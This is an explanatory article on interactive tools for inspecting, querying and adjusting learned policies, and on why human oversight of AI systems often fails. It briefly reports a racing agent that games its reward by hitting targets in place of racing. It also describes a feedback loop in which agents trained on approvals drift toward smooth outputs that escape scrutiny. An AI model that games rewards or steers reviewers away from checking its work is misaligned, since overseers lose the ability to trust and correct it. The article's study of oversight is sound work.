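# Interactive tools for understanding and controlling machine-learned policies

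## What is a learned policy, and what does it mean to inspect, query and adjust one?

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action, or to probabilities over several actions. A learned policy is one that a computer derives from data or reward, rather than one a programmer writes. Learned policies steer robots, order the posts in social media feeds and produce chatbot replies. Interactive tools let people inspect what a policy does, query it with their own questions and adjust it. This gives people a larger role than serving as a fallback, where they can only approve, stop or take over, often with little preparation. "Policy" in this sense is different from public policy, which means laws and government programmes. The two overlap only where a government might adopt a learned rule, such as a tax schedule.

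### States, actions and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sets out the standard definitions. A state is the information that describes the current situation, such as a robot's position, battery charge and distance to the nearest obstacle. An action is a move the program can make in that situation. Each action leads to a new state, and the reward function R(s, a) scores action a in state s. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards over a whole run. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with later rewards counting for less, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

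A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, π(s) = a. A stochastic policy gives a probability for each action, π(a|s), so it can choose different actions in the same state without malfunctioning. Many learning methods also estimate an action value, Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An action can have a high value even if it earns no immediate reward. For a delivery robot, recharging may be such an action because it makes later deliveries possible.

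The reward function is also distinct from the objective, which is what the policy actually pursues. In *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020) describe an agent that learned to drive a boat in a race. Its designers wanted it to race, but it earned more reward by hitting special targets along the track than by heading for the goal, so it went for the targets.

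Nothing in these definitions requires a robot:

| Policy | State | Action | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot controller | Camera images, joint angles, speed | Motor commands | Progress towards a goal, minus penalties for collisions |
| A feed's ranking system | The user's past behaviour and the posts available | Which posts to show, in what order | Accurate predictions of clicks, watch time or replies |
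| Learned tax rule | Incomes across a population | A set of tax rates | A score that combines, say, total output and equality |
| Language model | The text so far | The next token (a word or piece of a word) | Likely continuations of human text, then highly rated answers |

Some rows fit less closely than others. In a ranking system, the policy often consists of several learned models, each predicting one kind of behaviour, and a formula that combines their predictions. Engineers set the formula's objective weights, which determine how much each goal counts relative to the others. For a language model, a 500-token answer is a trajectory of 500 actions, and the state includes any instructions the company running the model has placed before the user's question. A tax rule acts rarely but affects everyone at once, and people may respond by working more or less, which changes the next state.

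### Why nobody can simply read a trained network

For a small problem, a policy can be a table with one row per state. Tic-tac-toe has a few thousand positions, and a person could check them all. No such table is possible for camera images or written text, so developers use a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions using numbers that are adjusted during training. Even a modest controller, with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and four outputs, contains 92,676 of these numbers, and large language models contain billions. A behaviour such as slowing down near people usually comes from thousands of numbers acting together, and the same numbers also contribute to other behaviours. A reader can therefore learn very little from the file that stores them, even with full access to it. The file also doesn't normally contain the reward function, which was used during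 training.

Gehrmann, Strobelt and colleagues (2019) write in *Visual Interaction with Deep Learning Models through Collaborative Semantic Inference* that most deep networks do not expose their internal reasoning, and they propose building models differently from the start. In reinforcement learning, Saulières counts 54 works on policies with an understandable form, such as rules, decision trees, equations or short programs, though not all of these works were intended to provide explanations. Another 34 leave the opaque policy in place and train a readable surrogate to imitate it. The surrogate is easier to follow, but wherever it differs from the original policy, the reader learns something false about the system that is running.

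With agents built on language models, an easier approach is to make everything around the network readable. Van Clief and McDermott (2026), in *Interpretable Context Methodology*, keep an agent's instructions and the output of each stage in plain text files, so that anyone with a text editor can check or change them before the next stage runs. They conclude that there is nothing to explain "because nothing was hidden". That is true of the files, but the step from one file to the next still runs through a network that nobody can read.

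### Three things a tool may offer

For example, a delivery robot chooses among three routes. It computes score = −time − w × risk for each and takes the route with the highest score. The objective weight w is the number of extra minutes the robot will accept to avoid one unit of risk.

| Route | Time (minutes) | Risk | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 8/3 | Score at w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
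| A | 10 | 2 | −12 | −15.33 | −18 |
| B | 14 | 0.5 | −14.5 | −15.33 | −16 |
| C | 13 | 1.5 | −14.5 | −17 | −19 |

At w = 1 the robot takes route A. Routes A and B tie when −10 − 2w = −14 − 0.5w, which gives 1.5w = 4 and so w = 8/3, or about 2.67. The robot takes A below that value and B above it.

Inspecting a policy means looking at its behaviour or its internals. A month of delivery logs shows that the robot took route A every day. With these three routes, that behaviour shows only that w is below 8/3, so w could be 1, 2.5 or even 0, which would mean the robot gives no weight to risk. Looking at the scores also shows that A won by 2.5 points.

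Querying a policy means asking one's own questions about it. A user might ask why the robot doesn't choose route B. At w = 1, B's four extra minutes lose 4 points, and its lower risk gains back only 1.5. With a what-if query, the user specifies a situation or an objective and asks what the policy would do. If roadworks added two minutes to route A, it would score −14 and still win. With three extra minutes, it would score −15 and fall behind B and C. A user could also ask at what weight the robot would switch routes, and get the tie point without watching any deliveries.

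Adjusting a policy means changing its later behaviour, but moving a slider does not always do this. Doubling w from 1 to 2 leaves the robot on route A, while raising it to 3 moves the robot to B. No value of w produces C, because C beats B only when w is below 1 and beats A only when w is above 6. Yet a person might reasonably want C, which is safer than A and quicker than B. Getting it takes a different kind of control, such as an instruction to find the fastest route with a risk of at most 1.5.

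This robot is also easier to adjust than most learned policies because it applies a visible formula on every trip. If developers had instead trained a network with w = 1 in its reward function, they couldn't change w directly in the finished network. They would have to retrain it with a new weight, unless they had designed it to take w as an input.

A tool can let people inspect, query or adjust a policy without letting them do the other two. A live map of the robot's position only allows inspection. A "Not interested" button on a feed is meant to adjust the ranking, but it doesn't show the user how. A stop button doesn't count as adjustment, because it ends today's trip without changing tomorrow's route.

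Gehrmann and colleagues draw similar lines between passive observation, where the interface presents fixed information, interactive observation, where the user can vary the input and see what follows, and interactive collaboration, where the user's feedback reaches into the model. They built a tool of the last kind for summarising documents. It relies on what they call a hook, an intermediate variable z that marks which words of the document are important enough for the summary. The model then computes

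p(next word | summary so far, document) = Σ_z p(next word | summary so far, document, z) × p(z | summary so far, document).

One part of the network predicts z, the choice of material, and another predicts the next word given z, so a user can see and overrule that choice before the model generates the sentence. This changes the current summary but not the model's parameters, so the correction does not carry over to the next document. Gehrmann and colleagues therefore distinguish shaping a decision from shaping the model, which matters to anyone who expects a correction to last.

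### Who is asking

What a person needs from such a tool depends on their relationship to the policy. Developers build and train the policy and can change anything in it, including the reward function. Operators run it daily, as a dispatcher runs a fleet of delivery robots. End users receive something from it, such as a parcel, an answer or a feed. People governed by the policy are subject to its decisions but may never use the system. In the robot example, route A saves the customer four minutes, while pedestrians along the way may bear much of the extra risk. The weight w sets this trade-off between time and risk, but the pedestrians have no interface that shows it to them.

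*Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) makes a finer division into creators, operators, executors (who make decisions informed by the system), decision-subjects, data-subjects and examiners. It argues that people's roles shape their goals and therefore what "interpretable" means to them. One person can hold several roles at once, as when someone scrolling a feed operates the app, is subject to its ranking and supplies data for training it. Gehrmann and colleagues use a shorter list of architects, trainers and end users, all of whom use the model. That list leaves out the pedestrian and the taxpayer, so a tool can serve everyone on it and still offer nothing to the people the policy acts on.

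### From MYCIN to sequences of actions

People were querying machines' decision rules well before neural networks became common. In the 1970s, Stanford researchers developed MYCIN to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics, storing its medical knowledge as if-then rules taken from experts. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule under consideration in the programming language Lisp. The group then had the rules translated into English, and Randall Davis turned the command into a WHY command and added a HOW command.

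*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces a session in which a physician could question the program's reasoning. When the program printed a question about whether an infection began in hospital, the physician could type WHY. The program then showed its current goal (finding the organism's category), three facts already established and the rule that needed the answer. Typing WHY again showed the higher-level goal, which was to identify the organism. Typing HOW showed the grounds for a fact. For one laboratory finding, the program printed "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered earlier. The program could give these explanations because its rules used only 60 basic components, each with an English template, and because it kept a tree of every goal it had pursued and every rule it had tried.

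*Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a companion system to MYCIN that lets an expert adjust rules as well as inspect and query them. In Davis's example, an expert rejects one of the bacteria on MYCIN's list. The system displays the rule responsible, which had applied only because the organism's category was unknown. The expert replies that the category should have been known, reviews the two rules that might have supplied it, finds both correct and concludes that a rule is missing. He types a new one in English. The system at first misinterprets his two lines as four conditions, and he corrects the error. Davis had created the fault by deleting a rule, so the session demonstrates the method on a case that was sure to have a simple repair.

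MYCIN's builders documented several limits of its explanations. The program could show which rule it had used but not the medical reason why the rule held. It did not keep track of the conversation, and some simple questions could mean four or five different things. In a later survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation system. The survey is evidence that physicians wanted explanations, but it does not show that reading them improved physicians' understanding of the program. MYCIN's builders also listed acceptance and persuasion, along with understanding, among their reasons for wanting explanations.

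MYCIN's experts could edit its rules because people had written them, but users of a learned model had to change it through examples. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003) proposed a loop in which people train a classifier, view its output and correct it. *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) describes Crayons, a tool based on this idea, in more detail. A designer who wants a hand tracker paints a few pixels of a photograph as "skin" and a few as "background", sees how the classifier labels the rest, and paints over its mistakes. Retraining had to take one to three seconds for the loop to feel interactive. Fails and Olsen rejected neural networks as far too slow for this and used decision trees, which could quickly discard most of the roughly 175 features computed for each pixel. The designer could see and fix the classifier's errors without needing to know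 what caused them.

Unlike a classifier's prediction, a policy's action changes the state that follows. The reason for an action therefore often lies several steps ahead, and an explanation based on the features of the current input may miss it. Some researchers use methods originally developed to explain classifiers, such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input feature contributed to a single prediction. Others have developed methods specific to reinforcement learning. Saulières sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of interactions or the policy as a whole.

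Correction became harder for the same reason. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe four places where human feedback enters a learning agent: the reward function, the policy, the choice of what to explore, and the estimates of value. The feedback always arrives after the action it concerns. A person who presses "bad" at a robot's tenth move may be objecting to that move or to the whole approach since the third, and the signal doesn't indicate which.

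## Why is it not enough to have a person who steps in when something goes wrong?

A common safeguard for a learned policy is a person who can step in but can neither query the policy nor adjust it. An approver allows or blocks a proposed action. A monitor watches the system run and can stop it. A standby operator takes control when the system fails or signals that it needs help. A dispatcher for delivery robots might do all of this in one shift, confirming a route past a building site, halting a robot that is blocking a doorway, and steering another out of a hedge by remote control. Each task requires the dispatcher to recognise at short notice that the machine is wrong and to know what to do instead.

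### What automation takes away from the rescuer

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on process plants and aircraft cockpits, that automation makes it harder for a person to step in when something goes wrong. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to monitor the system and take over in an emergency, while gradually losing the skills and knowledge that both jobs require.

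Operators who only monitor a process lose their manual skill first. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may be a novice again. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. An operator who is out of practice and sees an odd reading may not be able to tell whether the fault or his own clumsy correction caused it.

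Knowledge of the process fades too, because people acquire it by controlling the process and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need time to understand the current situation. Some manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone called to an emergency has to act without that preparation.

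Experiments going back to 1950 have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control.

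Bainbridge's last difficulty is that if a company installs a computer because it decides better than people do, the person checking it has no better standard to judge it by. She concluded that for people to check a computer's decisions in detail, it must make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even where that is less efficient. A trained neural network normally does not meet these conditions.

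She argued from earlier studies and did not test the whole argument in one experiment. She suggested remedies, such as a period of manual control in every shift or practice on a simulator. These cost money, and she thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training because their operators get the least practice.

### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

A skilled and alert person may still accept a system's wrong answer. Psychologists call this automation bias. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition in which people use the automated output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They may miss a problem because the system gave no warning (an error of omission) or follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission). The bias is strongest with reliable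 systems, because it makes sense to turn your attention elsewhere when the machine is nearly always right.

People also make the opposite mistake and override correct outputs. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer catches 6 of the 10 but also wrongly overrides 1 per cent of the 990 correct decisions, which is about 10. That leaves about 14 wrong decisions, 4 more than without the reviewer. Whether the reviewer is still worth having depends on how much worse a missed error is than a needless override.

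Many governments have nevertheless made human review a condition for using algorithms. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 documents: 23 passed or proposed laws, 8 pieces of official guidance, and 10 documents about disputed risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare. Some of these documents restrict decisions made solely by a machine, others stress the official's discretion to depart from the algorithm, and others require human review to be "meaningful". Green compared these requirements with research on how people work with algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the documents require.

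Green sees a second harm that follows from this. Having a reviewer makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, and when it fails, the blame can fall on a judge or caseworker instead of the agency that bought it or the company that sold it. Adding a reviewer does not justify adopting an untrustworthy algorithm. Green would have agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

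Sterz and colleagues do point to cases in which human operators caught errors made by automated systems. Green's criticism is also limited to human oversight as he defines it, which is judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision. It does not cover people who examine an algorithm's general behaviour and change it.

### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent generates plans and intermediate results faster than its user can read them. The user is supposed to check the agent's work but also wants the task finished, and a stream of approval requests encourages them to approve without checking. The agent also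 does the work that would have kept the user's skills fresh.

This is a position paper with no new experiment. It draws on research into automation, developers' accounts of their own work, and recent studies of AI use. In one of those studies, experienced programmers trusted that an agent would do what its plan said, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Another found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that is very different from showing that they would miss an agent's mistake. Much of the evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, so it is a plausible inference, not a finding, that months of supervising agents have the same effect.

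Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will push the next version of the policy towards smooth summaries over plans that invite scrutiny.

Their remedies include having reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's, planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and scheduling regular work without AI. They partly accept the objection that better tools would solve the problem, but reply that explanations require attention, which fatigue wears down, and can increase misplaced trust. An interface also can't make an unqualified reviewer competent or fully make up for an overly long session.

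### What an overseer needs, and what a tool can supply

Sterz and colleagues define oversight as effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The table applies these conditions to the robot dispatcher.

| Condition | Meaning | How the dispatcher might lack it | What an interactive tool could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An available action makes a real difference to the system or its effects | The stop button is broken | Controls over the route or the objective weight |
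| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | The robot leaves its usual route and nobody can see why | Logs, explanations and what-if queries |
| Self-control | The person can choose an action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive | The shift is so dull that the dispatcher's mind wanders | Little, since this depends on rest, workload and job design |
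| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk | The company pays a bonus for fast deliveries | Nothing, since this depends on motives and incentives |

In Sterz and colleagues' list of helpful factors, the technical features contribute only to causal power and epistemic access. Self-control and fitting intentions depend on training, exhaustion and conflicts between roles, among other things. Sterz and colleagues reached these conclusions by argument and say that parts of them need considerable empirical research. Interactive tools might still help a little with attention. Bainbridge observed that manual operators notice abnormal readings on the instruments they use to control the process. Someone who regularly queries a policy may likewise notice more than someone who waits for an alarm, though her observation concerned manual control.

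Sterz and colleagues also warn against "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to influence the system. The delivery robot's risk slider comes close to being one, because moving it from 1 to 2 changes the weight but not the route. A dispatcher needs epistemic access to find out how much causal power a control provides.

### Blocking an action or changing the policy

A person can have all four qualities and still face the same errors every day. Blocking an action prevents that error but doesn't change the policy, which will choose the same action the next time the situation comes up. The reviewer in the earlier example catches 6 of 10 errors a day. If the same situations come up every day, the system makes 2,500 errors in a year of 250 working days. The reviewer blocks 1,500 of them and 1,000 get through, not counting wrongful overrides.

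Suppose somebody investigates the errors and finds that half have one cause, such as a map that marks a school playground as a public path. Correcting the map permanently removes those 5 errors. The table shows this case and some variations, all with invented numbers.

| Arrangement | Errors per day | Share caught | Get through per day | Get through in 250 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer only | 10 | 60% | 4 | 1,000 |
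| More accurate reviewer | 10 | 80% | 2 | 500 |
| Half the errors fixed, no reviewer | 5 | 0% | 5 | 1,250 |
| Half the errors fixed, same reviewer | 5 | 60% | 2 | 500 |
| Half fixed, but the change adds 2 new errors | 7 | 60% | 2.8 | 700 |
| Half fixed, and the reviewer's attention slips | 5 | 20% | 4 | 1,000 |

Fixing half the errors achieves as much as raising the reviewer's catch rate from 60 to 80 per cent, and nobody has to keep up the extra effort every day. But without a reviewer, the fix lets more errors through than the original reviewer did. Its benefit also disappears if the reviewer becomes careless because errors are rarer, a risk suggested by research on vigilance. A change can also cause new errors, so somebody has to check the altered policy.

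Blocked actions can help improve a policy if someone collects them and looks for their cause. Simply retraining the system on the reviewer's decisions is riskier. Each day's data would label 6 errors as errors and the other 4 as approved, which could start the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

### Robotaxis that ask for advice

Robotaxi companies employ remote workers who advise a car while it keeps driving itself. When the car meets a confusing situation, it can send a question to a worker, who looks at the camera feeds and replies, perhaps by suggesting a lane. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, says these workers "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only a separate US-based team, which handles crashes and safety incidents, could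 move a stopped car.

Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one worker for about 43 cars, so the arrangement works only if most cars need no help most of the time.

This avoids part of the takeover problem, because the worker does not have to regain control of a moving car within seconds and the question identifies a particular difficulty. But the worker is asked only when the car's software detects a difficulty. If the software handles a situation wrongly without detecting one, the worker receives no question. An answer also settles only the case at hand, and the car's policy stays the same unless the company later uses such answers to change it.

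A remote worker's advice can also be wrong. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven US operators of autonomous vehicles about their remote assistance, and all seven said their driving systems would ignore dangerous advice. The office replied that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on that claim. A car that follows every instruction will carry out the worker's mistakes, but letting it reject instructions gives the worker less control than the job description suggests.

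### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
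- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

Another article, 26(2), requires the organisation using the system to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Several of the items concern understanding, so this requires more than a stop button. Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in the text, though little in it corresponds directly to their condition that the overseer have fitting intentions. They criticise it for mixing a very concrete requirement, the stop button, with vague ones, and for singling out automation bias among many psychological problems. It also doesn't require the overseer to understand the system's input. The powers it lists over outputs and operation are mainly to reject a result or interrupt a run,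 and it doesn't require that an overseer be able to change how the system decides next time. Lasting correction is largely left to the provider, which has separate duties such as monitoring the system after sale.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed them without changing the wording of Article 14. *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that businesses were worried by the lack of standards and guidelines. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended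 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes, so Article 14 may take longest to reach government algorithms of the kind Green studied.

### When a fallback is enough

Having a person ready to step in takes little setup, because a stop button works on any policy, even an opaque one, and requires no access to the network's internals. Stepping in is also faster than finding the cause of an error and retraining the policy, and someone has to prevent harm in the meantime. A newly changed policy needs watching too.

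Some dangers are so obvious that a person can respond without an explanation. Sterz and colleagues count it as effective oversight when someone sees a factory robot about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. Bainbridge accepts manual shutdown where the process can safely be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, but she would automate shutdown where it is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight cannot be switched off, and failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response.

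Limiting a person's choices can improve decisions. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the machine proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, that answer is used. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. On certain tasks, this restriction made the joint decisions more accurate.

A named approver also makes it clear who authorised an action. According to Sterz and colleagues, though, a person is morally responsible only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. If the approver lacks any of these, their signature shows little more than who was on duty, and Green's worry about misplaced blame applies.

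A fallback therefore works best when the danger is visible in time, stopping is safe and the error is unlikely to recur. The delivery robot's choice of route A meets none of these conditions well. The robot arrives on time every day, so no single trip seems to give the dispatcher a reason to press the button. The extra risk to pedestrians comes from the weight w, which stays at 1 however many trips the dispatcher stops.

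## How can people ask a trained agent what it does and why?

A dispatcher who suspects that a delivery robot takes too many risks could watch every trip, but that would take as long as the trips themselves. A quicker option is a policy summary, a short video of selected moments from an agent's behaviour. An agent is a program that acts by following a policy. The summary is a static explanation because the designer chooses the formula that selects the moments. Query tools offer interactive explanations, in which the user asks a question and the tool looks for an answer in recorded behaviour, a simulation or a simplified copy of the policy.

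### What a highlight reel includes

HIGHLIGHTS, a summary method that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, runs the agent in a simulator and gives every state an importance score:

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

The score is the difference between the action values, Q(s, a), of the best and worst available actions. HIGHLIGHTS keeps the states with the highest scores and shows a short clip around each. Here are some invented values for the delivery robot:

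| State | Action values | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| At the kerb of a busy road | wait 18, cross −40 | 58 |
| Battery nearly empty | recharge 15, carry on −5 | 20 |
| At the depot, choosing a route | A −12, B −14.5, C −14.5 | 2.5 |
| On an empty pavement | straight on 20, swerve 19 | 1 |

A summary with room for two clips would show two reassuring scenes, the robot waiting at the kerb and the robot going to recharge. It would leave out the choice of route, which ranks third, even though that is where the robot trades pedestrians' safety against delivery time. A small gap means only that a choice makes little difference to the robot's expected reward, and the same choice may matter a lot to somebody else.

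The score also relies on the agent's own estimates. If the robot never encountered ice during training, it may estimate the same return for driving fast and driving slowly on an icy pavement. That state would then score close to zero, and the summary would omit it even though it is dangerous.

Other formulas can produce different summaries. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) ranks states by the best action value minus the average, whereas HIGHLIGHTS subtracts the worst value. Suppose one state has action values of 10, 10, 10 and −30, and another has 10, −15, −15 and −15. HIGHLIGHTS scores the first state higher, by 40 to 25, because one action there is disastrous. *Why?* scores the second higher, by 18.75 to 10, because only one action there is any good. Both are sensible measures of importance, but the viewer can't choose between them.

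### Turning many states into one sentence

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes a method that lets a user ask a robot when it takes a particular action and get a sentence in reply. The method needs a list of predicates, which are yes-or-no features that describe a state in words. It finds the states where the robot takes that action and looks for the shortest description that separates them from the other states.

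Suppose the delivery robot has three predicates: a pedestrian is ahead, the traffic light is red, and the battery is low. These make eight combinations, and the robot waits in six of them. Listing all six would be accurate but tedious. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure for simplifying logical formulas, merges those that differ in only one predicate. The robot waits for a pedestrian whether or not the battery is low, so the battery condition can be removed. It also waits for a pedestrian whether the light is red or green, so the light condition can be removed too, leaving only "a pedestrian is ahead". Applying the same steps to red lights reduces the six combinations to "the robot waits when a pedestrian is ahead or the light is red".

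A "why not" question works in a similar way, by comparing the current state with similar states where the robot does take the other action.

The answer can only use predicates that somebody has written. If the robot stops because low sun blinds its camera, and there is no predicate for glare, the method will describe those stops using whichever available features happen to coincide with them. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) add in *ASQ-IT* that Hayes and Shah's approach requires access to the agent's code and accepts only questions that fit its templates. The answers can also become very long when an action has many separate conditions.

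### Why, why not and when

PolicyExplainer, the tool that Mishra and colleagues built, replaces the sentences with diagrams. It first records which action the policy takes in each state and then trains a decision tree to reproduce those choices. Each fork in the tree compares one feature with a threshold, so the path from the top of the tree to an action amounts to a rule. The tool uses these rules to answer three questions:

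- **Why this action?** It displays the rule that covers the current state.
- **Why not that action?** It finds the most similar state in which the policy takes the action the user has in mind, and displays the rules for both states together.
- **When does the agent take this action?** It displays the three rules for that action that cover the most states.

In one demonstration, a robot on a four-by-four grid has to bring two boxes to a goal. It can carry both at once but always delivers one before collecting the other. A user sees it pass the second box and asks why it moved east instead of picking the box up. The rules for these two actions differ in the robot's remaining capacity, which is 1 when it passes the box and 2 when it picks one up. The user then asks when the robot picks up a box, and the answer confirms that it does so only when it is carrying nothing.

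That rule lets the user predict what the robot will do next. But the answer to "why" only gives the conditions under which the robot passes a box, just as an answer to "when" would. It doesn't explain why training produced this behavior, so a user who wanted to correct it still wouldn't know whether to change the reward function or the training.

PolicyExplainer takes its rules from a decision tree that copies the policy, whereas MYCIN displayed the rules it ran on. Mishra and colleagues report that the tree agreed with the policy in at least 99 per cent of states, but in a task with 5,000 states it could still differ from the policy in up to 50. They measured agreement on the same states they had used to build the tree, which is reasonable if the list of states is complete, as it is for a small grid. Their third example, a policy that recommends HIV drugs, uses continuous measurements such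 as cell counts, which they reduced to 568 important states. The 99 per cent figure doesn't guarantee that the tree matches the policy for a patient who falls between those states.

The "why not" answer also depends on how the features are scaled, because the tool measures the similarity of two states as the straight-line distance between their lists of features. If one feature is a count in the thousands and another runs from 0 to 1, the first will largely determine which state is nearest, unless someone puts them on a common scale.

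Ten computer science graduate students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning tried both PolicyExplainer and a text tool based on Hayes and Shah's method. They viewed explanations of a simulated taxi's decisions, told the experimenter when they thought they understood, and rated what they had seen. All ten preferred PolicyExplainer's diagrams and, on average, rated them significantly higher for understanding, trust and ease. Several students gave up on the text explanations. The students never had to predict what the taxi would do, so the study shows that they felt they understood its decisions, but not whether their understanding was correct.

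Three HIV researchers also tried the tool while a team member operated it for them. One said it "actually makes us think and check about the other possibilities". Another asked whether a physician's response could change the policy, which PolicyExplainer does not allow.

### From a menu to a video clip

ASQ-IT responds to a user's query with videos of the agent, which the user then interprets. In pilot studies, Amitai and colleagues let people type whatever they wanted to see. For an agent that plays the video game Frogger, people typed requests such as "The Frog can jump longer", which no search program could act on reliably. The researchers therefore switched to drop-down menus, which allow 30,000 different queries about a simulated car on a four-lane motorway.

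Suppose a user wants to see how the car gets from the top lane to the bottom one when it starts behind another vehicle. The user fills in the menus like this:

- Start: lane 1, behind a car
- End: lane 4
- Constraint: "behind a car" changes along the way

ASQ-IT translates these choices into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Engineers normally use it to check that hardware or software meets its specification. Besides "and" (∧) and "not" (¬), this query needs F, meaning "at some point", and G, meaning "from here to the end":

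(lane-1 ∧ behind) ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane-4

The first part describes the opening frame. The second requires a frame with no car ahead. The third requires the car to stay in lane 4 from some point until the clip ends, so the last frame must show it there.

The tool then converts the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads one frame at a time and keeps track of how much of the pattern it has found. For this query, the automaton first waits for a frame in lane 1 behind a car (stage 0), then for a frame with no car ahead (stage 1), then for lane 4 (stage 2). Here it reads a short invented recording:

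| Frame | Lane | Behind a car? | Stage after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | yes | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | no | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | no | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | yes | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | no | match found |

At frame 7, the search has found where a matching clip ends but not where it starts, so a second automaton reads backwards from frame 7 until it reaches a valid starting frame. Frames 6 and 5 fail because the car isn't in lane 1. Frame 4 is valid, so the user sees frames 4 to 7, and the search continues from frame 8. If the user changes the constraint to "stays constant", this clip no longer matches, because the road ahead is clear in frame 5.

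The search reads each recording at most twice, so search time grows only in proportion to the recording's length. In a test with ten queries, the search took 0.19 seconds on average. Building the automaton took 1.16 seconds, and producing the video took 0.39 seconds.

ASQ-IT needs no access to the network's internals, and every clip shows something the agent really did. The selection of clips can still mislead. Suppose the car starts in lane 1 behind another vehicle 100 times, reaches lane 4 in 10 of them and crashes in the other 90. The query above returns only successful lane changes, because it requires the clip to end in lane 4. One study participant made this mistake by adding an end lane to challenge the agent and perhaps see it crash. The experimenter had to explain that the tool shows only clips that satisfy the query. Leaving the end state open would avoid the problem. An empty result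 is also ambiguous, since the agent may never behave that way or the library may lack an example.

### What the two ASQ-IT studies found

Amitai and colleagues first tested whether people without training in logic could understand the queries. They recruited 40 people online and excluded two who finished suspiciously fast. After about ten minutes of instruction and some time to explore the tool, participants answered six multiple-choice questions. In some, they matched a video or a description to the right query, and in others they matched a query to the right description.

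On four of the six questions, about 90 per cent of participants answered correctly, and on all six they did significantly better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. About 90 per cent of the errors came from confusing being behind a car with being in front of one, or from misunderstanding the constraints. Participants rated the tool as effective but were neutral about its efficiency. The study tested whether they understood the query language, but not whether they understood the car.

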